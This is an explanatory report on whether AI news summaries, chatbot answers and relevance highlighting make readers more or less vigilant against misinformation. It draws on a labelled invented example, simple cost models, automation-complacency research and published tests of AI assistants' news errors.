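# Do AI News Summaries and Relevance Highlighting Make Readers More or Less Vigilant Against Misinformation?

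## What are AI news summaries and relevance highlights, and what counts as vigilance?

An AI news summary is a short text that a language model writes from one or more news items, and that a reader sees beside those items or in place of them. A language model is software that produces text by predicting which words come next. In relevance highlighting, software marks passages in an article, or moves stories up a list, because it predicts that they matter to the reader. It doesn't change the original wording. Browsers, search engines, phones and chatbots now offer one or both. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that an average of 20% of people across nine countries said they had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week. In August 2026, 15% of US adults got news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, according to *The Share of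 Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026).

People disagree about whether AI news summaries and relevance highlights make readers more or less vigilant against misinformation (false information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive). Part of the difficulty is that "vigilant" can mean several things, and a tool may increase one kind of vigilance while reducing another.

### One article, four products

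Suppose the Eastmere Courier, an invented local newspaper, runs a story headlined "Fury as council votes to change town's water". The council has voted seven to four to disinfect the water supply with chloramine instead of chlorine from March. In the ninth paragraph, the reporter quotes a campaigner against the switch, who says the same change put forty people in hospital in the next town, Dunholt, last year. The reporter adds that the hospital did not answer questions. Nobody in Dunholt went to hospital because of the change, and the campaigner's claim is the only false one in the article.

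A credibility cue is any feature from which readers infer reliability, such as the outlet, the byline, the tone or the quoted evidence. Someone who reads the whole page here sees several, including a small paper's name, an excitable headline, and a claim that rests on one person with a stake in it. Some cues can mislead. The word "Fury" might make a careful reader also doubt the council vote, which did happen.

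If a reader presses the browser's summary button, three bullet points appear above the article, and the third is "Forty people in Dunholt went to hospital after the same switch." The Courier's name is still in the address bar, and the full story is still below. But the bullet omits that a campaigner made the claim and that the hospital has not commented, so it presents an allegation as fact. This is a failure of faithfulness, the degree to which a summary states only what its source states, whether or not the source is true. A bullet that kept the words "a campaigner claims" would be faithful, but the claim would still be false. The software might also skip the ninth paragraph, in which case someone who reads only the summary would never see the false claim and would need no vigilance to avoid it.

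An AI answer above search results takes the reader a step further from the original page. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) found that 77% of US adults come across such answers at least sometimes, though this covers all searches, not only news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google doesn't show its AI answers for some breaking-news queries but does show them for background ones. Suppose, then, that the reader types the background question "Is chloramine in tap water safe?" The software assembles a three-sentence answer from a health agency's page, the water company's page and the Courier. The last sentence mentions hospital admissions in Dunholt, and a few small links appear beside the answer.

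Without opening those links, the reader cannot see that the first sentence rests on a public agency and the last on one campaigner. All three sentences have the same even tone, and the sensational headline, which might have made the reader suspicious, is gone. Opening the original from a summary, a search result or a post is called click-through, and here it is the only way to get back to the ninth paragraph. Again, the product could do better. With several pages to compare, the software might find no support for the Dunholt claim and leave it out, or note that only a campaigner has made it. The Courier's own readers would not get that comparison.

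With a chatbot, there may be no page in view. The reader asks for a catch-up on Eastmere and receives a short paragraph with the Dunholt admissions in the middle. The reader often can't tell from the reply whether that sentence came from the Courier, another site or the text on which developers trained the model. Of the four products, the chatbot comes closest to the situation described in the Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, in which the article becomes "structurally optional" once machines are its main audience. But the reader can ask follow-up questions, so how much stays hidden depends partly on what they think to ask. Asking who reported the admissions may bring up the campaigner and the unanswered questions, restoring cues that the first reply dropped, but it may also produce a confident wrong answer.

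The feed is the only one of these that rewrites nothing. A news app puts the Courier's story at the top of the list for a reader who lives in Eastmere and often opens health stories. When the reader opens it, the sentence about forty people in hospital is highlighted in yellow, but the next sentence, about the hospital's silence, is not. The headline, byline and campaigner are all still there, in the newspaper's own words, but the reader cannot see why the software chose that sentence or what it moved down the list to make room for the story. Perhaps a rival paper did reach the hospital, and its story is now in fourteenth place.

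### What vigilance is

The term comes from *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), which argues that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against the risk that other people will misinform them, by accident or on purpose. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with a great deal of ordinary trust. The paper compares it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because each of them monitors the others' paths. This monitoring is usually too slight to notice, but it increases when somebody ahead is staring at the ground.

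So vigilance takes effort and varies with the occasion. Sperber and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute about memory experiments unrelated to news. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. Gilbert took this as a sign that the mind accepts first and examines afterwards. But nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so people had no reason to make the effort. When later experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter, such as that Patrick is a good father, the automatic acceptance disappeared. If Sperber and colleagues are right, low effort is a problem when something depends on the claim, and a reader who takes a sports result on trust has not failed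 at vigilance.

In this report, vigilance means the effort and skill a reader uses to judge whether a source and its claims deserve belief. A reader can have one without the other. For example, one reader may spend ten minutes on the Dunholt claim and end up believing it, while a nurse who works in Dunholt dismisses it at a glance.

### Publisher, claim and tool

Sperber and colleagues separate vigilance towards the source (who to believe) from vigilance towards the content (what to believe). A reliable source must be competent, meaning that it has real information, and benevolent, meaning that it intends to share that information. For the water story, vigilance towards the source means asking whether the Courier, the original publisher, checks what campaigners tell its reporters and whether it would exaggerate to sell papers.

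Judging an individual claim is different because, on their account, much of the checking takes little extra effort beyond understanding the claim. To make sense of a sentence, readers recall related beliefs, and in doing so they notice when the sentence conflicts with them. The nurse can check the claim this way, knowing what forty extra admissions would do to a ward. A reader who knows nothing about Dunholt or chloramine has no beliefs to compare with the claim and has to rely on the source.

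The AI tool is a third target of vigilance. Its forerunner in the 2010 paper is Google, which the paper describes people using as an "epistemic assessment engine", because they treat a high place in the results as a sign that a page is relevant and reliable. The paper describes this reliance as not entirely blind, since people adopted the search engine after seeing it succeed, and also as tentative. It suggests, as a question for research, that people then apply fairly ordinary vigilance to the page they open. Readers who get an AI answer and don't click through have no such page, so they can only check the tool's own text.

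Readers can sensibly ask whether a tool's summary is faithful, which sources it drew on, and what it left out. They also have reason to ask because, as Sperber and colleagues observe, each extra link in a chain of people passing on information should lower confidence in the original source, and the content tends to change unnoticed along the way. The campaigner told the reporter, the reporter wrote the article, and the software has now added another link. The usual cues to trustworthiness are poor guides here. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, a theoretical paper from science education, argues that a machine's fluent, confident prose reads as trustworthy whether or not it is. It is also awkward to look for benevolence in a language model, although readers can ask about the interests of the company that runs it.

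Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. Repeating the Dunholt figure because it was in a bullet point is over-reliance, but accepting the bullet about the council vote is not, even without checking it, because that bullet was correct.

Readers can become more careful about the claim, the publisher or the tool without becoming more careful about the other two. Someone who has stopped trusting local papers might ask a chatbot to vet every Courier story, and so grow warier of the publisher while accepting whatever the chatbot says. Another reader hears that AI summaries contain mistakes and opens the original each time, but then believes the ninth paragraph because it is in the original. That reader has become more careful about the tool and possibly less careful about the claim. A highlighted sentence could have a similar split effect if it leads a reader to examine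 the forty admissions closely but not to ask why the software picked them out. An experiment that measures only one kind of care can find a gain where the other two would show a loss, or the reverse.

### Ten true headlines and ten false ones

A second distinction is between discernment, the ability to tell true items from false ones, and general suspicion, the tendency to call items false whether or not they are. The two are easy to confuse because both lead readers to reject more falsehoods.

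A reader might judge whether each of twenty headlines is true, when ten are true and ten are false. At the start, this reader believes seven of the true headlines and four of the false ones. The reader is therefore right about thirteen headlines, having accepted seven true ones and rejected six false ones. The table compares this with two ways the reader might change.

| The reader | True headlines believed, of 10 | False headlines believed, of 10 | Correct judgements, of 20 |
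|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| More suspicious | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| More discerning | 8 | 2 | 16 |

The suspicious version of the reader now believes two false headlines instead of four, but also rejects two more true ones, so the number of correct judgements is unchanged. This reader has become harder to convince of anything. The discerning version also believes only two false headlines, and believes more of the true ones than before. A researcher who showed people only false headlines could not tell these two readers apart. A reader who rejects all twenty headlines catches every false one but makes only ten correct judgements, about as many as guessing would produce, and does not learn that the council voted.

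Kubsch uses terms from signal detection theory to make much the same distinction for AI output, between how well a person can tell sound output from unsound and how readily that person trusts output in general. Either can change without the other.

When AI tools are involved, it also matters how accurate the reader is without them. Unassisted accuracy is the share of items a reader judges correctly with no AI help available. Suppose the reader judges sixteen of the twenty headlines correctly with an AI tool on the screen, and twelve of a comparable twenty once the tool is gone. The reader's unassisted accuracy is 60%. The earlier score of 80% measures the person and the tool together, so it doesn't by itself show what the person could do alone.

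### The two positions

In *AI's got news for you*, a report for the British think tank IPPR, Powell and Jung (2026) describe the widespread concern that AI will supply inaccurate or biased information, but also regret the missed chances for it to improve the news. The arguments for and against these tools conflict, and how one weighs them depends largely on what one expects readers to do with the effort a tool saves them.

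The hopeful view is that people who read less of each article can be more vigilant about the parts that matter, because attention is limited. Few people will read nine paragraphs about disinfectant, and those who do may have little patience left to ask who the campaigner is. A summary gives them the substance in seconds and leaves more attention for judging the source. It can also omit emotional words, such as "Fury" in the headline, so that readers focus on the claim. Software that compares several reports can drop a falsehood that one newspaper printed, and a highlight can lead readers to the sentence that most needs a second look.

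Critics worry that readers will not use the effort they save to check what they read. A tidy answer feels complete, so readers don't open the original. They then miss the warning signs they used to judge an article by, such as the campaigner, the unanswered questions and even the lurid headline. The tool's own errors are added to the newspaper's, and readers can't detect either from the summary's prose. Highlighting directs readers to what the software predicts will matter to them, which may have little to do with whether it is true. Critics also fear a longer-term effect, because judging news takes practice and people who leave it to a tool may be worse at it when the tool is wrong.

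## When is it reasonable for a reader to check less?

Checking takes time, so even careful readers let most of the news through unchecked. Whether that is sensible depends on what a check would achieve. A reader has reason to check a claim when

*chance that it is false × harm of believing it × chance that checking reveals the error > cost of checking*

An invented resident of Eastmere reads about the Dunholt hospital admissions and wonders whether to buy bottled water. The resident thinks 5% of claims in the news are false, would give up an hour to avoid acting on a false one, and expects the original article to expose a falsehood 60% of the time. A check is then worth 0.05 × 60 × 0.6 = 1.8 minutes, so the resident should open the article if doing so takes one minute. If a good AI filter cuts the share of false claims to 2%, the same check is worth 0.72 minutes, less than the minute it takes,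 and the resident can reasonably skip it. A parent who mixes infant formula with tap water might put the harm at five hours, which would make the check worth 3.6 minutes even with the filter.

A reader who checks less after switching to AI news summaries has not necessarily become careless. Whether checking less is reasonable depends on how accurate the filter is, how hard it is to check, and how likely a check is to reveal an error. Checking is much harder for some readers than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists intermittent internet connections, expensive mobile data, paywalls and a shortage of local reference sources among the things that make AI answers harder to verify. The chance of finding an error depends on the method. Asking a chatbot to justify its answer is easy, but *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies, none of them about news, in which AI explanations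 made people more likely to agree with an answer whether or not it was right.

How much checking is reasonable also depends on whose harm the reader counts. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) formalises the rule for employees who hand tasks to an AI system. An employee weighs the effort of verifying against the chance that the AI is wrong, the chance of noticing the error, and the personal gain from correcting it. Because the employer may have more at stake, an employee can check as much as is personally worthwhile and still leave the employer worse off than before the AI arrived. This can happen without laziness or misplaced trust. A reader who forwards the Dunholt claim to two hundred neighbours is in a similar position, since most of the harm from an error would fall on other people.

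The rule so far treats checking as a yes-or-no choice. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a worker should spend checking an AI draft, assuming that each extra minute finds a smaller share of the errors. In its example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, and wastes ten hours if nobody finds it. Checking then saves time on average when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. The best checking time is 5 × ln(*q* / 0.85%) minutes, where *q* is the share of drafts with an error and ln is the natural logarithm. That is about nine minutes when 5% of drafts contain an error and about four when 2% do.

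The share of drafts that go out with an undetected error is 0.85% in both cases. The worker uses the whole benefit of the better AI to save time, so the finished work doesn't have fewer errors until the AI is good enough to need no checking. The exact result depends on the assumed pattern of search, and the share would change under a different pattern. Still, better tools may not automatically leave people with fewer errors, even when those people behave sensibly.

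### Counting false beliefs

To find out whether a reader ends up better or worse informed, one can count the falsehoods that get through:

*false beliefs = claims read × share false × share of false claims accepted*

The figures in this table are invented. The reader catches 60% of false claims without AI but only 30% with it, so the share they accept rises from 40% to 70%.

| | Claims read | Share false | Share of false claims accepted | False beliefs |
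|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 20 |
| With an AI tool that lets through few falsehoods | 1,000 | 2% | 70% | 14 |
| With an AI tool that lets through more | 1,000 | 4% | 70% | 28 |

The reader is less vigilant with either tool, but only one of them leaves the reader with fewer false beliefs. The reader breaks even when the share of false claims, *f*, satisfies 1,000 × *f* × 0.7 = 20, the original number of false beliefs, so *f* is about 2.9%. Judging whether a real news tool falls below a threshold like this requires measuring its error rate.

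If 2% of the items were false, this reader could stop catching falsehoods altogether and still hold 20 false beliefs, the same number as before. If 4% were false, the reader would still need to catch half of them to stay at 20. A very good filter can therefore make up for a complete loss of vigilance, but readers with a mediocre filter would need to stay nearly as careful as they were.

The calculation leaves several things out. Someone who saves time with summaries may read more of them. If that reader saw 1,500 claims and 2% were false, they would end up with 21 false beliefs, slightly more than without AI. They would also see 1,470 true claims instead of 950, which may be a fair exchange. The calculation also counts a wrong football score and a wrong drug dose as one false belief each. And because it counts only false beliefs, it doesn't show whether a reader is discerning or just suspicious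 of everything.

A more serious problem is that the filter may remove the falsehoods the reader would have caught anyway. Without AI, the reader in the example meets 50 false claims, catches 30 and believes 20. Suppose the tool removes exactly those 30. The reader still believes the other 20, so the tool has saved time but prevented no false beliefs. The reader's catch rate also falls from 60% to zero, which an observer might mistake for a loss of vigilance, although the reader is trying as hard as before.

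*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper on AI and misinformation, argues that AI mostly detects the generic features of misinformation and so misses falsehoods that lack them. Such a filter might flag the Courier's headline but pass the false sentence about Dunholt, which is written as plainly as the rest.

### Automation complacency

The worked example sets the tool's accuracy and the reader's catch rate separately. But research on pilots and other operators suggests that the catch rate falls as accuracy rises, because people monitor a machine less closely when it is usually right. Human-factors researchers call this automation complacency.

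Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing missed malfunctions than those with changing reliability.

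But in the same experiments, when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey, likewise describes complacency as occurring when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who glances at three bullet points while making breakfast is more like the busy pilot than the person who is only monitoring. If summaries did free readers' attention for judging sources, as their defenders hope, these experiments would give less reason for worry.

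Other work has found a similar pattern outside that simulator. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when the system does not explain its behaviour. In one experiment it describes, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people working manually. In a review of research on the use of automation, Parasuraman and Riley class such over-reliance as "misuse" and list workload and the automation's consistency among the factors that affect monitoring.

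In medicine, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's error when it has usually been reliable and they are handling several tasks near the end of a shift. It also warns that a usually accurate system may give a wrong answer with high confidence when a case is unfamiliar. In news, such a case might be a sudden event unlike anything in the software's training data. If errors are concentrated in stories about such events, a reader's good experience with routine stories is a poor guide to when to check.

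None of this proves that people check too little. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring below a normative rate and failing as a result, so calling an operator complacent requires first working out that rate. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people look at information according to its expected value and the effort needed to reach it. On that view, watching a reliable machine less can be a good use of attention, much as the checking rule implies.

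*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to calculate how often people should monitor automation in a flight simulation. In its model, the best monitoring strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, so the model does not support checking more reliable automation less often. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they should have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

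Even if complacency is real and readers miss a larger share of falsehoods, they can still believe fewer in total, as with the 2% tool in the table. The complacency findings weaken the hopeful case most when the filter is only slightly better than the unfiltered news, or when the errors it leaves are unusually harmful. Readers may also check less than the people in the simulator, who had the job of catching failures, because nobody assigns a newspaper reader to monitor a summary. We can't tell from the simulator results how much less they would check.

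### An error rate that readers cannot see

To apply the checking rule, readers would need to know the chance that a claim is false, and they don't. The 2% tool and the 4% tool produce equally fluent bullet points. Kubsch concludes that it is unfair to judge readers by a system's true reliability, and that they should be judged by the evidence they have. By that standard, a reader who believes a summary because it sounds confident has made a mistake even if the summary is right, but a reader who believes a false claim without any reason to doubt it has not. This seems a fair way to assign blame, although the second reader still ends up with a false belief.

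A reader could try to estimate the error rate by testing the tool. Lijo's paper uses a standard statistical result to set an upper limit on the true error rate, with 95% confidence, after a run of checks with no errors. In the example of the AI drafts, a worker would need 352 clean checks in a row to justify stopping. For the invented news reader, whose break-even share is 2.9%, the same formula gives 104. A tool that is wrong 2% of the time is good enough for this reader, but it would get through 104 checks without an error only about 12% of the time, so most readers who tested it would find a mistake and be left unsure. Larger samples would settle the matter, but they require auditors who can pool hundreds of checks, and an audit of political news is weak evidence about health stories.

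Readers who stop checking also stop learning whether they were right to stop. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 users who learn an answer's true quality only when they verify it. When they accept an answer without verifying it, they get a weaker signal that makes the answer seem better than it is. This assumption fits news well, because someone who wrongly believes that forty people in Dunholt went to hospital may never come across a correction.

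In Lijo's model, it is better to err on the side of distrust. When the AI makes errors in more than about 8.5% of drafts, a worker who thinks it is ten times more accurate than it really is loses about 33 minutes per task, including time lost to missed errors. A worker who thinks it is ten times less accurate loses about seven minutes. Lijo also tested false confidence, using AI reviewers in place of people. Reviewers given an error rate ten times too low checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. It is unknown whether human readers would respond as sharply. The asymmetry in the model comes from missed errors that each lose the worker ten hours, and very few news items cause a loss that large.

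A reasonable compromise would be for readers to check occasionally at random, and to look more closely at claims they mean to act on or pass on. These checks take little effort and give readers some continuing evidence of the tool's accuracy. They can't replace a published error rate, though, because one person's few checks can reveal a terrible tool but are too few to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one.

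### When everyone makes the same mistake

The calculations so far have concerned one reader. Suppose a thousand people each believe whatever their news source reports, and every source gets 2% of stories wrong. On average, 20 people per story will believe something false, whether the thousand are split among ten newspapers or all use one AI tool. If the ten newspapers have a hundred readers each and make their mistakes independently, a mistake usually misleads a hundred people, and the other nine hundred can contradict them. If everyone uses the same tool, 98% of stories mislead nobody, but the other 2% mislead all thousand people, who may have no neighbour who has read a different account.

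Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, warn of a related danger, "oracle-style" centralisation of knowledge. AI systems can combine searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation in one interface, whereas these used to be separate steps that each gave people a chance to notice a problem. They object to delegation without any structure, such as a requirement that the system show its sources and signal its uncertainty, but they don't conclude that relying on tools is bad in itself. People have handed over memory and calculation to writing and machines for centuries, and this has often reorganised mental work without weakening it.

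Many newspapers print the same agency copy, so they are not independent in practice, and relying on them differs less from relying on a single tool. A shared error may also be easier to find and fix. If 10,000 people see the same false sentence and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it, somebody almost certainly will, and one correction can then reach everyone. This works only if all the readers see the same text, the person who notices the error has somewhere to report it, and the company acts. A chatbot that words each reply differently in a private conversation largely fails to meet the first condition.

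Checking less is reasonable only if somebody else keeps checking. Kubsch notes that in science no individual has to catch every error, because colleagues may catch what one person misses. News readers could rely on other people in the same way, but if they all did, nobody would check. In Biswas's simulation, users who merely learned from one another's experiences came to agree more, without becoming more over-reliant. But when seeing others accept unchecked answers made it more attractive to do the same, a score for over-reliance, which weights each unchecked answer by how wrong it was, rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making other people's checks visible reversed this increase. The simulation assumes that people copy one another in this way, so it shows what such copying could do but is not evidence that news readers do it.

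### Distrust of people and trust in AI

Some readers may rely on AI because they no longer trust journalists, and a study of advice-seeking offers limited support for this idea. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge. For each situation, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as a guide. They chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%, but in a group of nine mostly factual situations they chose AI nearly three-quarters of the time. Students with less trust in priests, peers and adults tended to choose AI more often, a pattern the researchers call "deferred trust".

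The study did not test news or include journalists among the options. Its statistical models were weak at distinguishing students who chose AI from those who didn't, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 in the three situations the researchers examined closely, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On average, the students reported trusting adults and peers more than AI. A link between two attitudes measured at one time can't show that trust shifted from one source to the other, and students may have thought a chatbot was the best place to look up a date.

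If readers turn to AI news summaries because they distrust reporters, their reasoning is shaky, since the summaries are made largely out of journalism. Someone who leaves a newspaper for a chatbot because the paper is careless may get the same claim in calmer wording. Switching makes sense only if the tool improves on its sources, for example by comparing several reports. A tool can do that, but a reader's low opinion of reporters is no evidence that it has.

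*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues for keeping several human intermediaries, such as newspapers, broadcasters, podcasts and civic groups, with AI as one more fallible source among them. It mainly criticizes software that deletes or demotes false claims, so it applies more directly to ranking than to summaries. The paper argues that verifying such a filter is circular, because its developers must know that the claims it rejected were false, which requires a reliable way of selecting false claims. They can also test only a small sample of the filter's decisions. Public argument between rival intermediaries can expose mistakes that the developers missed and explain to particular groups of people why a claim is wrong, which deleting the claim cannot do.

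The problem is less circular than this suggests. The Dunholt hospital has admission records, and an auditor could compare them with the summary without first trusting either the software or the Courier. Many factual claims in the news can be checked in a similar way. The circularity argument is stronger for disputed questions with no such record, where a filter built around one body of experts could suppress a minority view that later proves right.

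The paper also raises an objection to its own proposal, the "symmetry problem", which is that bad intermediaries can imitate whatever good ones do to earn trust. It concedes that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, and argues that pretending to have one would be worse. This is little help to someone with ten minutes for the news. Comparing several rival outlets takes more effort than checking one claim, and by the checking rule most readers will seldom find it worthwhile. A summary could reduce that effort if it showed the disagreement, for instance by reporting that the Courier quotes a campaigner on forty admissions while a rival paper quotes the hospital denying them.

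## Do AI news tools keep false claims out or add new ones?

A summary that put the hospital's denial next to the campaigner's claim would help people in Eastmere, most of whom would never have opened the rival paper. Researchers can study how often real products do this, and how often they make things worse, by examining the tools without asking readers anything.

A tool blocks a falsehood when it leaves out, corrects or challenges a false claim already in circulation. It repeats one when it passes the claim on. It creates one when its answer contains a falsehood found in none of its sources, such as a bullet in which the council votes nine to two. In the false-belief equation, blocking lowers the share of claims that are false, creating raises it, and repeating leaves it about the same. Some cases are mixed, such as the browser's bullet about Dunholt, which repeats a false claim but also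 presents an allegation as fact.

### Faithful summaries of false articles

A tool that only summarises faithfully will pass on an article's false claims along with its true ones. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of AI errors published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes what happened when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Microsoft's Copilot what NATO does. Copilot answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden was still waiting to join, but Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the membership to 32. The answer accurately reflected the 2023 CBC story it cited, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

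A sentence in a summary can also be true but unfaithful to its source. For example, the cited page may not mention the subject, or the tool may have corrected an error in the source, such as the one in the Courier's ninth paragraph. Comparing a summary with its source is enough to check whether it is faithful, but checking whether it is true requires evidence from elsewhere.

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes software that looks for such evidence. Two language models from different companies compare each claim in a news summary with the original article, Wikipedia and the open web, and a third model makes small edits to the claims that seem wrong. This improved the summaries' factual consistency in tests. But the accurate and inaccurate versions of the test summaries differed by only a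 few words, so the result doesn't show whether the software would catch a false claim in the original article.

### Fifteen pieces of propaganda

The most useful recent evidence on whether AI tools block or repeat false claims is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods and rates news sources. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives about current events that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and one that assumed the falsehood was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so the second question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

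In mid-July the researchers entered the 30 queries into six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and the four largest search engines. NPR then compared the results with NewsGuard's fact checks. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or the sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time.

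NPR used a looser standard to compare AI with ordinary search. An AI answer failed only if it did not challenge the falsehood in any way, and a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did, although overall they still debunked the narratives most of the time. Google's AI Overviews usually debunked the falsehood, Bing's summaries usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the queries, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

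The standard for search was lenient because a single accurate link anywhere on the first page was enough to pass, whether or not a reader would have opened it. For people who only look at the top link or two, chatbots may have a bigger advantage over search than NPR found, and the AI summaries may be no worse than the links.

A more important limitation for vigilance is that all 15 narratives were false. A tool that rejected every premise would have scored perfectly, like the reader who disbelieves all twenty headlines. Chatbots sometimes reject true stories. In the EBU and BBC study described below, the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. The answer was that this was a misconception, possibly caused by science fiction films or misinformation. But two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned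 eight days.

Google objected that the queries were rare and unrepresentative, and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The first objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how often ordinary searches go wrong. But people who have just seen a rumour are likely to search for it in the rumour's own terms, as the leading questions do. Researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre also found that AI Overviews sometimes reinforced conspiratorial ideas already in the search terms.

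Some answers both repeated a falsehood and cast doubt on it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video, made to look like it came from the French magazine Le Point, claiming that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI's answer attributed the story to Le Point, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no official French or Ukrainian confirmation had been found. NPR did not count this caveat as a debunk, and it could have helped only people who read that far.

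### When tools can find a correction

AI tools can handle the same story very differently. When NPR's researchers asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, it traced the reported numbers to Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. When NewsGuard asked Copilot in Mandarin about such a petition, Copilot repeated the false claim and cited AmigoNews.net, which belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites.

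Whether an AI tool repeats false claims depends heavily on what sources it can find. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, 2025), a small-scale analysis, reports little evidence that Russia is "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with disinformation. Chatbots can instead cite Kremlin-linked sites because of data voids, subjects on which little credible information exists. Consistent with this explanation, a working paper by University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack, cited by NPR, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

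This makes it harder to say how much the chatbots' good record helps readers. If tools block falsehoods best when somebody has already published a correction, a careful person with a search engine might have found the same correction, and the tool would have saved effort without preventing a false belief. But tools can also find corrections that most readers would miss. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory whose only debunking was in Turkish. An AI tool found the debunking and summarised it, which few English-speaking readers could have done.

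A new local falsehood like the Dunholt claim is a harder case than any of these, because no fact-checker has looked at it and the Courier's page may be the only one that mentions it.

### Errors in ordinary answers

AI tools can also introduce false claims even when nobody intends to deceive. In December 2024, the BBC complained about a notification that Apple's iPhone software had produced by condensing BBC news alerts. The notification appeared under the BBC's name and falsely said that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. After further errors and complaints, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

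*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest international studies of errors in AI assistants' answers to news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. The 30 core questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and were not designed to trip the assistants up. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

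They found at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of the answers to the core questions, and at least one issue of any kind, including minor ones, in 81%. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

The 45% includes accurate answers that cited nothing or cited a page that didn't support them, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for each of the other three assistants, and this raised the overall figure considerably. The four had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

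Even the 20% figure includes both falsehoods the assistants created and ones they repeated. Some errors came from old pages. Copilot, for example, answered a question about bird flu by announcing a vaccine trial in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Other errors had no source. When asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave three quotations. The reviewers couldn't find two of them in the cited articles or anywhere else they looked, and the third changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them. Invented quotations are especially bad for vigilance because readers use quotations to judge credibility.

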